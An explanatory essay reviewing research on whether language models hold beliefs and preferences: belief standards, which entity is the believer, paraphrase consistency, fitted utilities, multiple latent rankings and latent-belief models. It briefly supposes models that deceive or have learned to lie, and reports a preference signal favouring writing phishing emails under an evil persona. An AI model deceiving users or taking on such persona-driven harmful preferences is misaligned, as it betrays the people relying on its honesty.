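Whether an answer worked out on request counts as a belief depends largely on how the representation is organised. If a mind stores sentences, then "the Nile is 6,650 km long" and "the Nile is longer than the Danube" are separate entries, and getting from one to the other takes inference. Some philosophers think the mind uses something more like a map. Moving a mountain on a map changes its distance from everything else with no further inference. A model that placed rivers along an internal scale of length would in a sense already represent the Nile as longer than the Danube, even if it had never stored that comparison separately. Maps have trouble representing contradictions, so if a model contradicted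 itself about the rivers, that would be evidence against a single map of this kind.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) sets out four standards that an internal representation should meet before researchers treat it as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that what researchers read from the representation should mostly be true on questions the model should be able to answer. Herrmann and Levinstein want beliefs to help explain why models succeed, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. They limit the test to settled facts, which excludes questions about free will or the economy in 2050. But within that limit, true claims also tend to be easy to verify online, so researchers can mistake a representation of verifiability for a representation of truth.

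Coherence requires the readings to fit together. The reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" should match the reading for "the dog is to the left of the cup", and degrees of belief should at least roughly obey the laws of probability. Researchers can check this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities of even and odd should still add up to 1. Coherence is also too weak by itself, because readings that track whether most Westerners believe a claim could be equally coherent.

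Uniformity means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this standard is partly for researchers' convenience. What counts as uniform may change as researchers' tools improve. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject.

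Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it writes. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If researchers alter its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" to register as false, and the model then recommends the newspaper, they have some evidence of use. The test is harder to run in general, because a model trying to deceive someone would benefit from true beliefs as much as an honest one would.

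None of these standards requires the representation to exist before the question. A verdict that appears in the activations only as the model reads "Is the Nile longer than the Danube?" could be accurate, coherent, uniform and used. An unstable verdict would fail the coherence standard. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also stay steady over time, though they think it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. They conclude that saying the model has beliefs is probably not helpful if no representation comes close to meeting the four standards.

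### Does a belief have to aim at truth?

According to *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024), a representation can guide what a model writes without being a belief. We can learn about wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow has no beliefs about wildlife. Even in a human mind, some representations are not beliefs. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not, because beliefs are supposed to be true.

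Early training, in which a model learns only to predict text, sets no such standard. If a false picture of the world predicts the text better, training favors it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that models with only this training generally have no beliefs, however well they represent the world. Later training can change that by rewarding truthful answers. A camera that ties a model's internal states to its surroundings can also change it, as can training text chosen because it is true.

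Herrmann and Levinstein reject a related argument, that a system built to predict text can't track truth. They reply that evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans track truth. Hofweber and colleagues can grant that a text predictor tracks truth, but they deny that it malfunctions when it gets something wrong. On their view, the evidence against belief would come from how a company trained the model, for example if it rewarded only answers that users liked. They admit that human raters reward what they think is true, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that some raters may have no settled view. Oddly, Hofweber and colleagues' account also implies that two models with identical weights, which no question or probe could tell apart, could differ in whether they have beliefs. This could happen if one company chose its training text for being true and the other got true text by luck.

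For models that do have beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues define the strength of a belief by the answers the model would give. Let $A$ be the total probability of replies that say yes to "Is it the case that $p$?", and $D$ the total probability of replies that say no. The model's credence, or degree of belief, in $p$ is

$$\mathrm{cr}(p) = \frac{A}{A + D}.$$

Suppose a model is asked whether the Nile is longer than the Danube, and it gives yes-type replies a probability of 0.72, no-type replies 0.08 and evasions the remaining 0.20. Its credence is the yes-type share of the non-evasive replies, which is 0.72/0.80, or 0.9. This definition works for constructed answers as well as stored ones, but not for models that have learned to lie. If the same model also has a credence of 0.9 that the Danube is longer, its credences are inconsistent, because the two claims can't both be true and their credences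 should not add up to more than 1. Herrmann and Levinstein would count this as evidence that the model has no belief on the matter. Hofweber and colleagues can say instead that the model, unlike a toaster, is subject to standards of rationality and has irrational beliefs, as people sometimes do.

### Who would hold the belief

So far, "the model" has meant whatever holds the beliefs. But Wilder's candidates for that role included both the model alone and the model plus a conversation, and philosophers have proposed others. Many models can also play different characters, or personas, such as the helpful assistant that companies train them to be.

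| Possible believer | What it is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One set of weights, in all conversations | Different conversations call for incompatible beliefs |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | One conversation moves between servers, and each server handles many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model within one conversation | Its apparent beliefs and values change abruptly partway through |
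| Thread | The whole conversation, even if a company switches models during it | The new model forms different internal states from the same text |
| Instance-persona | One character during one conversation | The belief-like states stay the same when the character changes |
| Model-persona | The mechanisms behind one character, in all conversations | Characters shade into one another with no natural boundaries |

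In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours the view that we talk to threads, which are virtual entities tied to a conversation's memory. Jonathan Birch thinks nothing in a conversation lasts long enough to be a believer, because only the transcript and the weights connect one step to the next. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend the opposite view, that the characters in these conversations could have minds and mental states of their own.

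Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by pointing to the activations that attention carries forward. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" appeared before Claude began the line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If a different model took over after "His hunger", it would receive the words but not that plan, and might end the line with "habit". For this reason, Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

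They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, an open model, using a conversation that had led it to talk as if it were conscious. They kept the text the same but shifted the activations stored for the model's own earlier words towards its usual assistant character. When asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one called itself a "language model", all ten times in each case. So the model relies on its earlier activations. But this is a weaker reply to Birch than it looks, because a server can rebuild nearly the same activations from the text when no one has edited them. Beckmann and Butlin accept this, and argue that a believer could persist even if its activations were rebuilt.

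Personas may affect a model's preferences more than its answers about river lengths. Beckmann and Butlin cite work on an internal signal of how much a model likes a task. While the model played the assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email. The signal for phishing became strong when the model played an evil character. A model's preference about which river to write a poem about might likewise belong to the character it is playing.

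Whether conflicting answers about the rivers amount to self-contradiction depends on what counts as the believer. If two instances disagree because only one has read an article with a wrong figure for the Danube, neither contradicts itself, but a single believer spanning both conversations would hold both views. Beckmann and Butlin discuss a similar case for the model-persona and think the model-persona could survive it as a mind with many separate branches, whose beliefs differ because their experiences differ.

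## Asking the same question in different words

In a rewording test, researchers ask a model the same question in different words and keep the rest of the context the same, so any conflict between its answers comes from the wording. Paraphrase consistency is how often the model gives the same answer across these rewordings. Factual questions are the easiest to test because researchers can also check which of the conflicting answers is right.

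### Facts in several wordings

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a collection of 328 fill-in-the-blank sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, early language models that predict missing words, often filled the blank differently when the wording changed but the fact did not.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 newer models on questions from four benchmarks and let them answer in their own words. SimpleQA contains questions about obscure facts with short answers, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of a popular misconception. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and MATH-500 contains harder ones.

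GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, following tips such as reordering clauses or sounding more formal. Faghih and colleagues discarded versions that shared at least 80% of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. The researchers used deterministic decoding, the equivalent of temperature 0, to rule out sampling as a cause of variation. Judge models then marked each factual answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

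The researchers compare four kinds of accuracy:

- Original accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right in the benchmark's own wording.
- Average accuracy is the share of wordings it gets right, averaged over questions.
- Any-paraphrase accuracy is the share of questions it gets right in at least one wording.
- All-paraphrase accuracy is the share it gets right in every wording.

They call the difference between the last two the reliability gap. The mismatch rate is the share of questions whose result under the original wording differs from the most common result across wordings. They also count conflicting sets, which are questions whose result changes with the wording.

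Suppose a model answers four questions about rivers, each in its original wording and four others:

| Question | Original wording | Other wordings | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 4 of 4 right | Right |
| 2 | Right | 1 of 4 right | Wrong |
| 3 | Wrong | 3 of 4 right | Right |
| 4 | Wrong | 0 of 4 right | Wrong |

Original accuracy is 2/4, or 50%. Average accuracy is 10 right answers out of 20, also 50%, and taking the most common result for each question gives 50% again. The effect of wording isn't visible in these three figures, but the mismatch rate is 50% because questions 2 and 3 came out differently once the wording changed. Any-paraphrase accuracy is 75% and all-paraphrase accuracy is 25%, so the reliability gap is 50 points.

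The real results look like a milder version of this. Average accuracy never differed from original accuracy by more than 7.3 points. Yet when Qwen 3 1.7B, a small open model, answered TruthfulQA, the most common results were exactly as accurate as the original ones (16.9%) and still differed from them on 23% of questions. Up to 48% of question sets contained a conflict, depending on the model and benchmark. The four accuracies for some of the larger models were:

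| Model and benchmark | Original | Average | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen 3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 80.3% | 87.6% | 69.8% |

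The averages stay flat because gains and losses cancel. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had originally got right, meaning that most wordings no longer led to a correct answer. It gained 7.2% of those it had originally missed. Each group is just over 4% of all questions. Faghih and colleagues point out that this is evidence against the explanation that models have only memorised the benchmarks' exact wording from their training text, because rewording should then mostly make their answers worse.

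Some of the conflict has little to do with knowledge. On SimpleQA, Qwen 3 1.7B gave conflicting results on 47% of questions but answered only 2.4% correctly in at least one wording. So in nearly all the conflicting cases, the wording affected whether it answered wrongly or declined to answer. The results can also understate inconsistency, because two different wrong numbers in a maths problem both count as incorrect. For Qwen 3 0.6B on GSM8K, an average of 84% of a question's wordings produced the most common verdict (right or wrong), but only 67% produced the most common number.

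### Does one right answer show that the model knew?

Faghih and colleagues conclude that models often have the relevant knowledge but fail to retrieve it consistently. They argue that lucky guesses are too rare to matter. If someone asks for the capital of France, a model that doesn't know has thousands of cities to choose from, so even one correct answer is strong evidence that it knew.

This assumes that a model without the answer guesses blindly. A model might know that a treaty dates from the 1920s without knowing the year, which gives it about one chance in ten. If each wording prompts an independent guess that is right with probability $p$, the probability of at least one right answer in $n$ wordings is

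$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With nine wordings, about the number per question on GSM8K, this is 1% when $p$ is 0.001 but 61% when $p$ is 0.1. The model may well store the decade, which is real knowledge, but any-paraphrase accuracy doesn't distinguish this from storing the year if one of the guesses happens to be right.

Among the SimpleQA questions that GPT-4.1 missed in their original wording, it got 20.4% right in at least one other wording. By the same formula, guesses with a 2.8% chance of success would be enough to produce that figure, assuming eight rewordings per question. But such guesses would almost never be right in most of a question's wordings, and GPT-4.1 was right in most wordings for 7.2% of the questions it had missed. So about a third of the apparent recoveries are hard to put down to luck, and for those it is plausible, as the authors argue, that the model stored the fact and the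 original wording failed to call it up. The other two-thirds could be lucky or partly informed guesses. For GPT-4o, the share that is hard to put down to luck is smaller, because it got 16.3% of its missed questions right in at least one other wording but only 3.6% right in most wordings.

A better control would be to ask the original question eight more times with sampling on, and see how often at least one of those answers is right. If rewording did no better, there would be little reason to think it unlocks knowledge. Faghih and colleagues describe repeated sampling as a complementary approach and do not make this comparison.

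In one test of whether the supposed hidden knowledge could be used, models wrote several rewordings of a SimpleQA question before answering it. Six of seven models then got more questions right, but most of them also attempted far more. GPT-3.5 went from attempting 49% of questions to 81%, while its correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%, so a smaller share of its attempts succeeded. For GPT-4.1, that share barely changed, from 44% to 45%. The gains look more like increased guessing than better retrieval.

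"Retrieval" is also an odd word for solving a maths problem, where the model has to calculate. The Qwen 3 models can answer with or without a long chain of thought, so comparing the two modes is a rough way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. Reasoning reduced the mismatch rate on MATH-500 for all six model sizes, and for the largest it fell from 6.2% to 2.1%. On SimpleQA, reasoning increased the mismatch rate for four of the six, including the largest, where it rose from 15.0% to 20.5%. The versions with reasoning were tested on somewhat fewer questions. These results are what one would expect if writing out the steps makes calculations more consistent but does little for facts that the model has stored weakly or not at all.

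All-paraphrase accuracy has the opposite weakness, since one faulty rewording can make a question count as failed. On GSM8K, annotators agreed with the checks on only 92.4% of rewordings, and each question had about 8.4 rewordings. If the remaining 7.6% are faulty and fall at random, nearly half the questions have at least one version that asks something slightly different ($1 - 0.924^{8.4} \approx 0.48$). When the researchers kept only rewordings that GPT-5 also approved, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while GPT-3.5's stayed at about 13%. Bad rewordings therefore account for a fair part of GPT-4.1's inconsistency and almost none of GPT-3.5's. The paper also gives conflicting figures for GPT-4.1's all-paraphrase accuracy on GSM8K, 70.0% in one place and 87.2% in another. Its figures for the two factual benchmarks are consistent.

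The reliability gap grows as more rewordings are added, even if the rewordings are perfect. A model with a 50% chance of answering each wording correctly has an expected gap of 50 points with two wordings and more than 99 points with nine. The gap is useful for comparing models on the same set of questions, but it doesn't measure how much hidden knowledge a model has.

The newest of the 13 models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, came out in April 2025, more than a year before the study. Larger Qwen 3 models generally answered more consistently than smaller ones, so current models probably do better on questions like these.

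### Fitting a ranking to a model's choices

Preferences have no correct answers, so researchers check whether a model's choices are consistent with each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked which outcome they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers.

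They then fitted utilities, which are numbers for how much a chooser values each outcome. In their version the utility of an outcome $x$ varies randomly around an average $\mu_x$, and some outcomes vary more than others. The model then picks $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{s}\right).$$

Here $s$ is the square root of the sum of the two outcomes' variances, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the parrot's average utility is 1 higher than another gift's and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick the parrot 84% of the time. When one set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, a single ranking is enough to describe them.

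Mazeika and colleagues found that utility functions fit the preferences of larger models better. They also counted cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Deciding each pair by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns are cyclic. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were cycles. The researchers conclude that value systems have emerged in language models and become more coherent with scale.

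That is good evidence that the choices aren't random from one pair to the next, but pooling the two orders hides one kind of instability. If a model always replies "A", each outcome wins half the time after the swap, and the pooled data look like indifference rather than an effect of format. Larger models expressed firmer preferences after pooling, so they can't have been choosing by position alone. Still, a pooled preference is an average over formats, while a user who asks once gets the answer to a single format.

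Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, measured the format effects. They gave five models, among them GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys, sometimes reversing the order of the answer options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. They compared the resulting shifts with the differences between people in 15 countries, whose average answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than that. The researchers also found instability in a hiring task, where models judged cover letters rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism.

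Khan and colleagues then returned to the forced choices, and report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues did not replicate once the model could say it was indifferent. The two results are compatible. A model might lean very slightly but consistently towards one outcome, and a forced choice would turn such leanings into an orderly ranking. It is debatable whether a leaning should be called a "preference" if it vanishes when the model may decline to choose. It is at least a stable disposition, and we can use it to predict what the model will do when it has no third option.

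Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, give more reason to expect stability. They described a traveller to nine open models and asked how likely that person was to fly to each of 300 American airports. When they repeated the request, a model's most probable destinations settled quickly. Changing the model also changed the answers more than changing the prompt did. On a distance measure where 0 means identical distributions, Llama models of different sizes were 0.36 to 0.50 apart, while changes to the prompt moved the answers by 0.13 to 0.33.

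A shift of 0.33 is still close to the difference between two models, though some of those prompt changes altered the traveller or the season, which ought to affect the answer. Repeating an identical request shows only that sampling adds little noise, and the preferences belong to an imagined traveller. The finding is evidence against the view that models' choices are arbitrary from one request to the next, but it doesn't show how a model would answer for itself in another format.

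### What models endorse and what they choose

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which others infer from their choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) looked for a gap between the two in models. They asked a general question, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, in ten wordings. They then described particular cases, such as a self-driving car that can swerve. They measured deviation as the absolute difference between how often a model endorses a principle in general and how often it follows the principle in the cases. A model that endorses a principle in nine of the ten wordings but follows it in half the cases has a deviation of 0.4.

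The average deviation over 23 general questions was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one question about risk, GPT-4.1 had the maximum deviation of 1, meaning it always endorsed one principle and always acted on the other.

These figures probably overstate the inconsistency. In one version of the car case, swerving saves five people but kills two. Someone who would sacrifice one person but not two has a reason to change their answer. Another general question is whether *people* put looks above money when choosing a partner, while in the corresponding cases the model has to choose a partner as "Peter" or "Kate". A model can report what most people do and then choose differently without contradicting itself.

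The size of the measured gap also depends on which answers researchers allow. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, first in the abstract and then through 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflict. They ranked the values from each set of answers and computed the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match and about 0 when they are unrelated. With forced choices throughout, Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When the models could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, and the researchers ignored those replies, its correlation rose to about 0.7. When the models could give neutral replies to the dilemmas as well, many models' correlations fell to around zero or below.

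The rise suggests that models have some firm preferences that hold in both the abstract question and the dilemma, and that forced choice mixes these with answers that reflect little or no preference. Converse similarly distinguished people who have opinions from people who pick a side because an interviewer asks. The fall is harder to interpret. Many models chose a neutral reply so often that few other answers were left to build a ranking from, and a low correlation based on so few answers doesn't necessarily mean that the preferences conflict. A model that answers "depends" may also still have a preference, since the answer could be a habit of caution that companies trained into it.

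Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking into its instructions before showing it the dilemmas. In many models, including all those in the Claude family, this made the choices match the ranking less well, which should not have happened if the models were already using the ranking to choose. The ranking may therefore be a summary of how a model answers abstract questions and not something it uses elsewhere.

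### Cycles and multiple rankings

*Utility Engineering* treats leftover contradictions as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested that assumption on seven open models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models compared every pair of items from sets of 50, with four wordings of the question, both orders of the items and random labels. Two tasks were factual and asked which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The other two asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

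Suppose a model picks $i$ over $j$ and $j$ over $k$, each at least half the time. If its choices come from one ranking plus the same kind of noise for every item, it should pick $i$ over $k$ at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. The researchers tested this rule, and nearly every model broke it on nearly every task by more than noise could explain. Significant violations remained when they looked at one wording and one order at a time.

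The rule is stricter than a ban on cycles. Picking $i$ over $j$ 90% of the time, $j$ over $k$ 90% and $i$ over $k$ 60% breaks the rule without creating a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also allow some outcomes to be noisier than others, and that alone can cause violations. Their formula cannot produce a cycle in which each choice wins more than half the time, because $x$ beats $y$ that often only if $x$ has the higher average utility. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B would have the car hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

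They explain such cycles as a mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself. For example, a model asked which river it would rather write a poem about might rank them Nile, Danube, Rhine a third of the time; Danube, Rhine, Nile another third; and Rhine, Nile, Danube the rest. It would then choose the Nile over the Danube, the Danube over the Rhine, and the Rhine over the Nile, each two-thirds of the time. No single ranking can produce this cycle, even though each answer follows a consistent ranking.

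In their statistical model, each answer comes from ranking $k$ with probability $\pi_k$. Item $i$ has a score $\theta_{ik}$ in that ranking, and a share $\alpha_k$ of answers are coin tosses, which gives

$$p_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

To check whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise, the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted them at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on isotopes and the car dilemmas.

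Whether a topic concerns facts or values does not reliably predict how many rankings a model needs. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for cities, isotopes and car dilemmas, but the equivalent of about three for jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed one for isotopes and nearly five for cities. Having a single ranking is also not evidence that a model knows the subject. Chawla and colleagues suspect that some models had a single ranking of isotopes because they knew too little about them to be confused in more than one way.

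DeepSeek-R1 14B's inconsistency in ranking cities by population was concentrated in particular cities. Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, came third in two of the model's rankings, which together accounted for 41% of answers, but forty-first in its main ranking. This would not happen if the model stored one population figure for Denver and always used it. The model might instead store several conflicting associations with the city and use whichever one the comparison brings up, much as Zaller and Feldman thought people answer from whichever considerations come to mind.

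Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave *as if* they had several rankings. They allowed at most five rankings, and their method became less reliable at five, so results close to that limit are uncertain. Errors correlated across items could also look like separate rankings. A model with no rankings could produce the same pattern if it worked out each answer by comparing different features, such as age in one pair and occupation in the next.

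### Making one option better

If a model prefers ten minutes of human happiness to some alternative, it should still prefer the happiness when it is stronger. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each, changing a single property. For happiness, the seven steps run from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense joy the person has ever felt. Each model compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, which produced 3,000 curves per model.

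A curve passes if the model never picks the happiness less often as the happiness gets stronger. If the model picks it 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time across the seven steps, the curve passes. If the fifth figure drops to 45%, the curve fails.

MINT's *Incoherent Values?*, a summary from the lab behind the paper, reports that models picked the better of two steps 97.3% of the time when they compared them directly. But on average only 59.5% of the curves passed. When the fixed alternative was saving one alligator from death, GLM-4.5 twice chose the happiness less often after it became more intense.

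The contrast between 97.3% and 59.5% is the most interesting result for the question of storage. If a model had a stored value for each version of happiness, the order it gets right in direct comparisons should carry over to comparisons with the alligator. Instead, the models seem to do well when two descriptions appear side by side and they can identify which has more of something. Comparing happiness with an alligator offers no such shortcut, so the model has to weigh the two somehow. People's answers depend on the task in a similar way when they choose one bet but put a higher price on the other.

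The 59.5% figure makes the models sound more erratic than they are. Each curve has six upward steps and fails if any of them dips. If dips were independent, a model that avoided them 92% of the time at each step would pass about 60% of the curves. Even a dip from 90% to 85% counts as a failure, although the model still prefers the happiness both times and its preferences contain no cycle. The test can also be too lenient, since a model that always saves the alligator passes with a flat curve.

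Comparisons between models are easier to trust because every model faces the same rule. In the GPT-5.4 family, reasoning raised the pass rate from 25% to 58% for the smallest model, Nano, from 54% to 74% for Mini, and from 41% to 59% for the full-sized model. Nano with reasoning did better than the full-sized model without it. Mini beat the full-sized model both with and without reasoning, so size did not reliably help, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues found. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but it had also written the first drafts of the steps, which may have given it an advantage.

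### What consistent answers can and cannot show

If a model gives the same answer to many wordings of a question, it is probably not constructing the answer from irrelevant features of the question, but it may still be constructing the answer when asked. Qwen 3 32B with reasoning solved more than 93% of the MATH-500 problems in every wording by writing out a solution each time. A model that had memorised the answers would get the same score.

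A model can also be consistent because it rarely answers. Llama 3.1 8B had a mismatch rate of 2.6% on SimpleQA, compared with 13.9% for GPT-4.1, because it declined to answer 96% of the questions.

Inconsistency is also ambiguous, because a model may store a fact that some wordings fail to call up, as GPT-4.1 apparently did with some of the questions it first missed. Chain of thought, where the model writes out its steps, helps a little in identifying the cause. If an inconsistent answer becomes consistent with chain of thought, the model probably had trouble constructing it. If the answer stays inconsistent, as answers about the obscure facts in SimpleQA mostly did, the model may lack the information it needs or have no reliable way to retrieve it.

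A test also detects only the influences it varies. In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, rewording the questions would not have exposed the effect of the social security numbers if the numbers had stayed in view throughout. Requiring a model to choose can similarly affect its answers without being detected. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of the options but always required "A" or "B", so their data could not show how much of the ranking depended on that requirement.

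## Testing whether one estimate lies behind many answers

A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease might state that figure, call the disease somewhat unlikely, and still order a test. All three answers could come from one estimate, but paraphrase consistency can't test for this because the answers are supposed to differ. Smolin and Wilder test for such an estimate in language models by inferring it from some of a model's answers about a case and checking whether it predicts the others.

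### Sixteen questions about each case

The cases come from three domains, with 500 in each. A medical case is the profile of a person in a US health survey, and the unknown is whether that person has chronic kidney disease. A game case is part of the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players with hidden roles try to work out who the werewolves are, and the unknown is whether a named player is a werewolf. A scientific case describes a survey experiment with two conditions, and the unknown is whether condition A produced the higher average result.

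Each model answered 16 prompts about every case. One asked for a probability as a number. Two offered five options each, either verbal ratings of how likely the event was or ranges of probability. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 asked for decisions under stated terms, in three framings:

- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
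- Bet: gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, and lose 1 point otherwise.
- Costs: missing a sick patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one.

These three versions call for the same decision. Someone who gives the disease probability $p$ expects to gain $rp - (1-p)$ points from a bet that wins $r$ points or loses 1, and this is positive when

$$p > \frac{1}{r+1}.$$

A 4:1 bet is therefore worth taking when the probability of winning is above 20%, and the same calculation applies to the costs. Smolin and Wilder used $r$ = 2, 4, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

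Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering. Each of the 16 answers about a patient had its own separately sampled reasoning, so the answers shared only the model's weights and the patient's profile.

### Inferring the number

Smolin and Wilder assign each case a number $z$ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Nobody observes $z$ directly, so it is a latent belief. For the stated probability, they assume

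$$a_{\text{prob}} \mid z \sim \mathrm{Beta}\big(z\phi,\,(1-z)\phi\big).$$

The reports average $z$, and $\phi$ controls how tightly they cluster around it. If $z$ is 0.3 and $\phi$ is 20, the model's reports average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. For yes-or-no prompt $j$, they assume

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0,$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Because $\beta_j$ is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely, and a larger $\beta_j$ makes the switch from "no" to "yes" sharper. The model is equally likely to say either when $\mathrm{logit}(z) = -\alpha_j/\beta_j$. This is its fitted threshold, which may differ from the one in the prompt.

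The researchers kept the formulas rigid because flexible enough formulas could encode any pattern of answers in a single number, so success would not be evidence that one estimate lies behind the answers. They fitted the formulas on one set of cases and tested them on another. For each test case, they inferred $z$ from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

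Suppose $z$ is 0.3 and someone offers the model bets at 2:1 and 4:1. To predict choices in framings or domains that they left out of the fitting, Smolin and Wilder use a version of the formula that includes the prompt's own threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(a = 1 \mid z) = \alpha + \beta\,[\mathrm{logit}(z) - \mathrm{logit}(\tau)].$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the predictions are:

| | Bet at 2:1 | Bet at 4:1 |
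|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 33.3% | 20% |
| Expected gain | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 = −0.1 | 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 = 0.5 |
| Chance of accepting, $\beta$ = 1 | 46% | 63% |
| Chance of accepting, $\beta$ = 4 | 35% | 90% |
| Chance of accepting, $\beta$ = 10 | 18% | over 99% |

A belief of 0.3 requires refusing one bet on the disease and accepting the other. A model with a low $\beta$ tends to choose the answer its estimate supports, but would often look inconsistent to someone who saw only one answer to each question.

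### Stronger models are easier to predict

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two values. Chance is 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers ($R^2$). Weaker models scored much lower. Their decisions followed $z$ only loosely, while the strongest models came close to switching at a fixed threshold.

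A model can reach high concordance by following a crude rule. For example, a model that always rated older patients as riskier would rank the patients similarly in all 16 answers.

The transfer tests are stricter. The researchers fitted the formula to two framings and predicted decisions in the third, did the same with the three domains, and then combined the two tests. To do well, a model has to rank patients consistently and also switch from "no" to "yes" at roughly the odds in the prompt. For the strongest models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and $R^2$ was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions became much less accurate.

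The fitted thresholds help explain why. GPT-5.6 Terra's were close to the instructed ones in all three framings, Qwen3 32B's were further off, and Gemma 3 4B's were further still. Models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to take the same action under another framing. For example, a model might screen patients above 20% when told to use that threshold but take the equivalent 4:1 bet only above 35%. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since a person who dislikes risk would do the same. They suggest that weaker models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities, so they convert the same belief into an answer on a different scale under each framing.

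For the strongest models, a single stated probability captured over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers together. For example, if the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the stated probability alone gave 0.87, the share would be 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, since chance is 0.50. For weak models, the stated probability was a noticeably poorer summary of the other answers.

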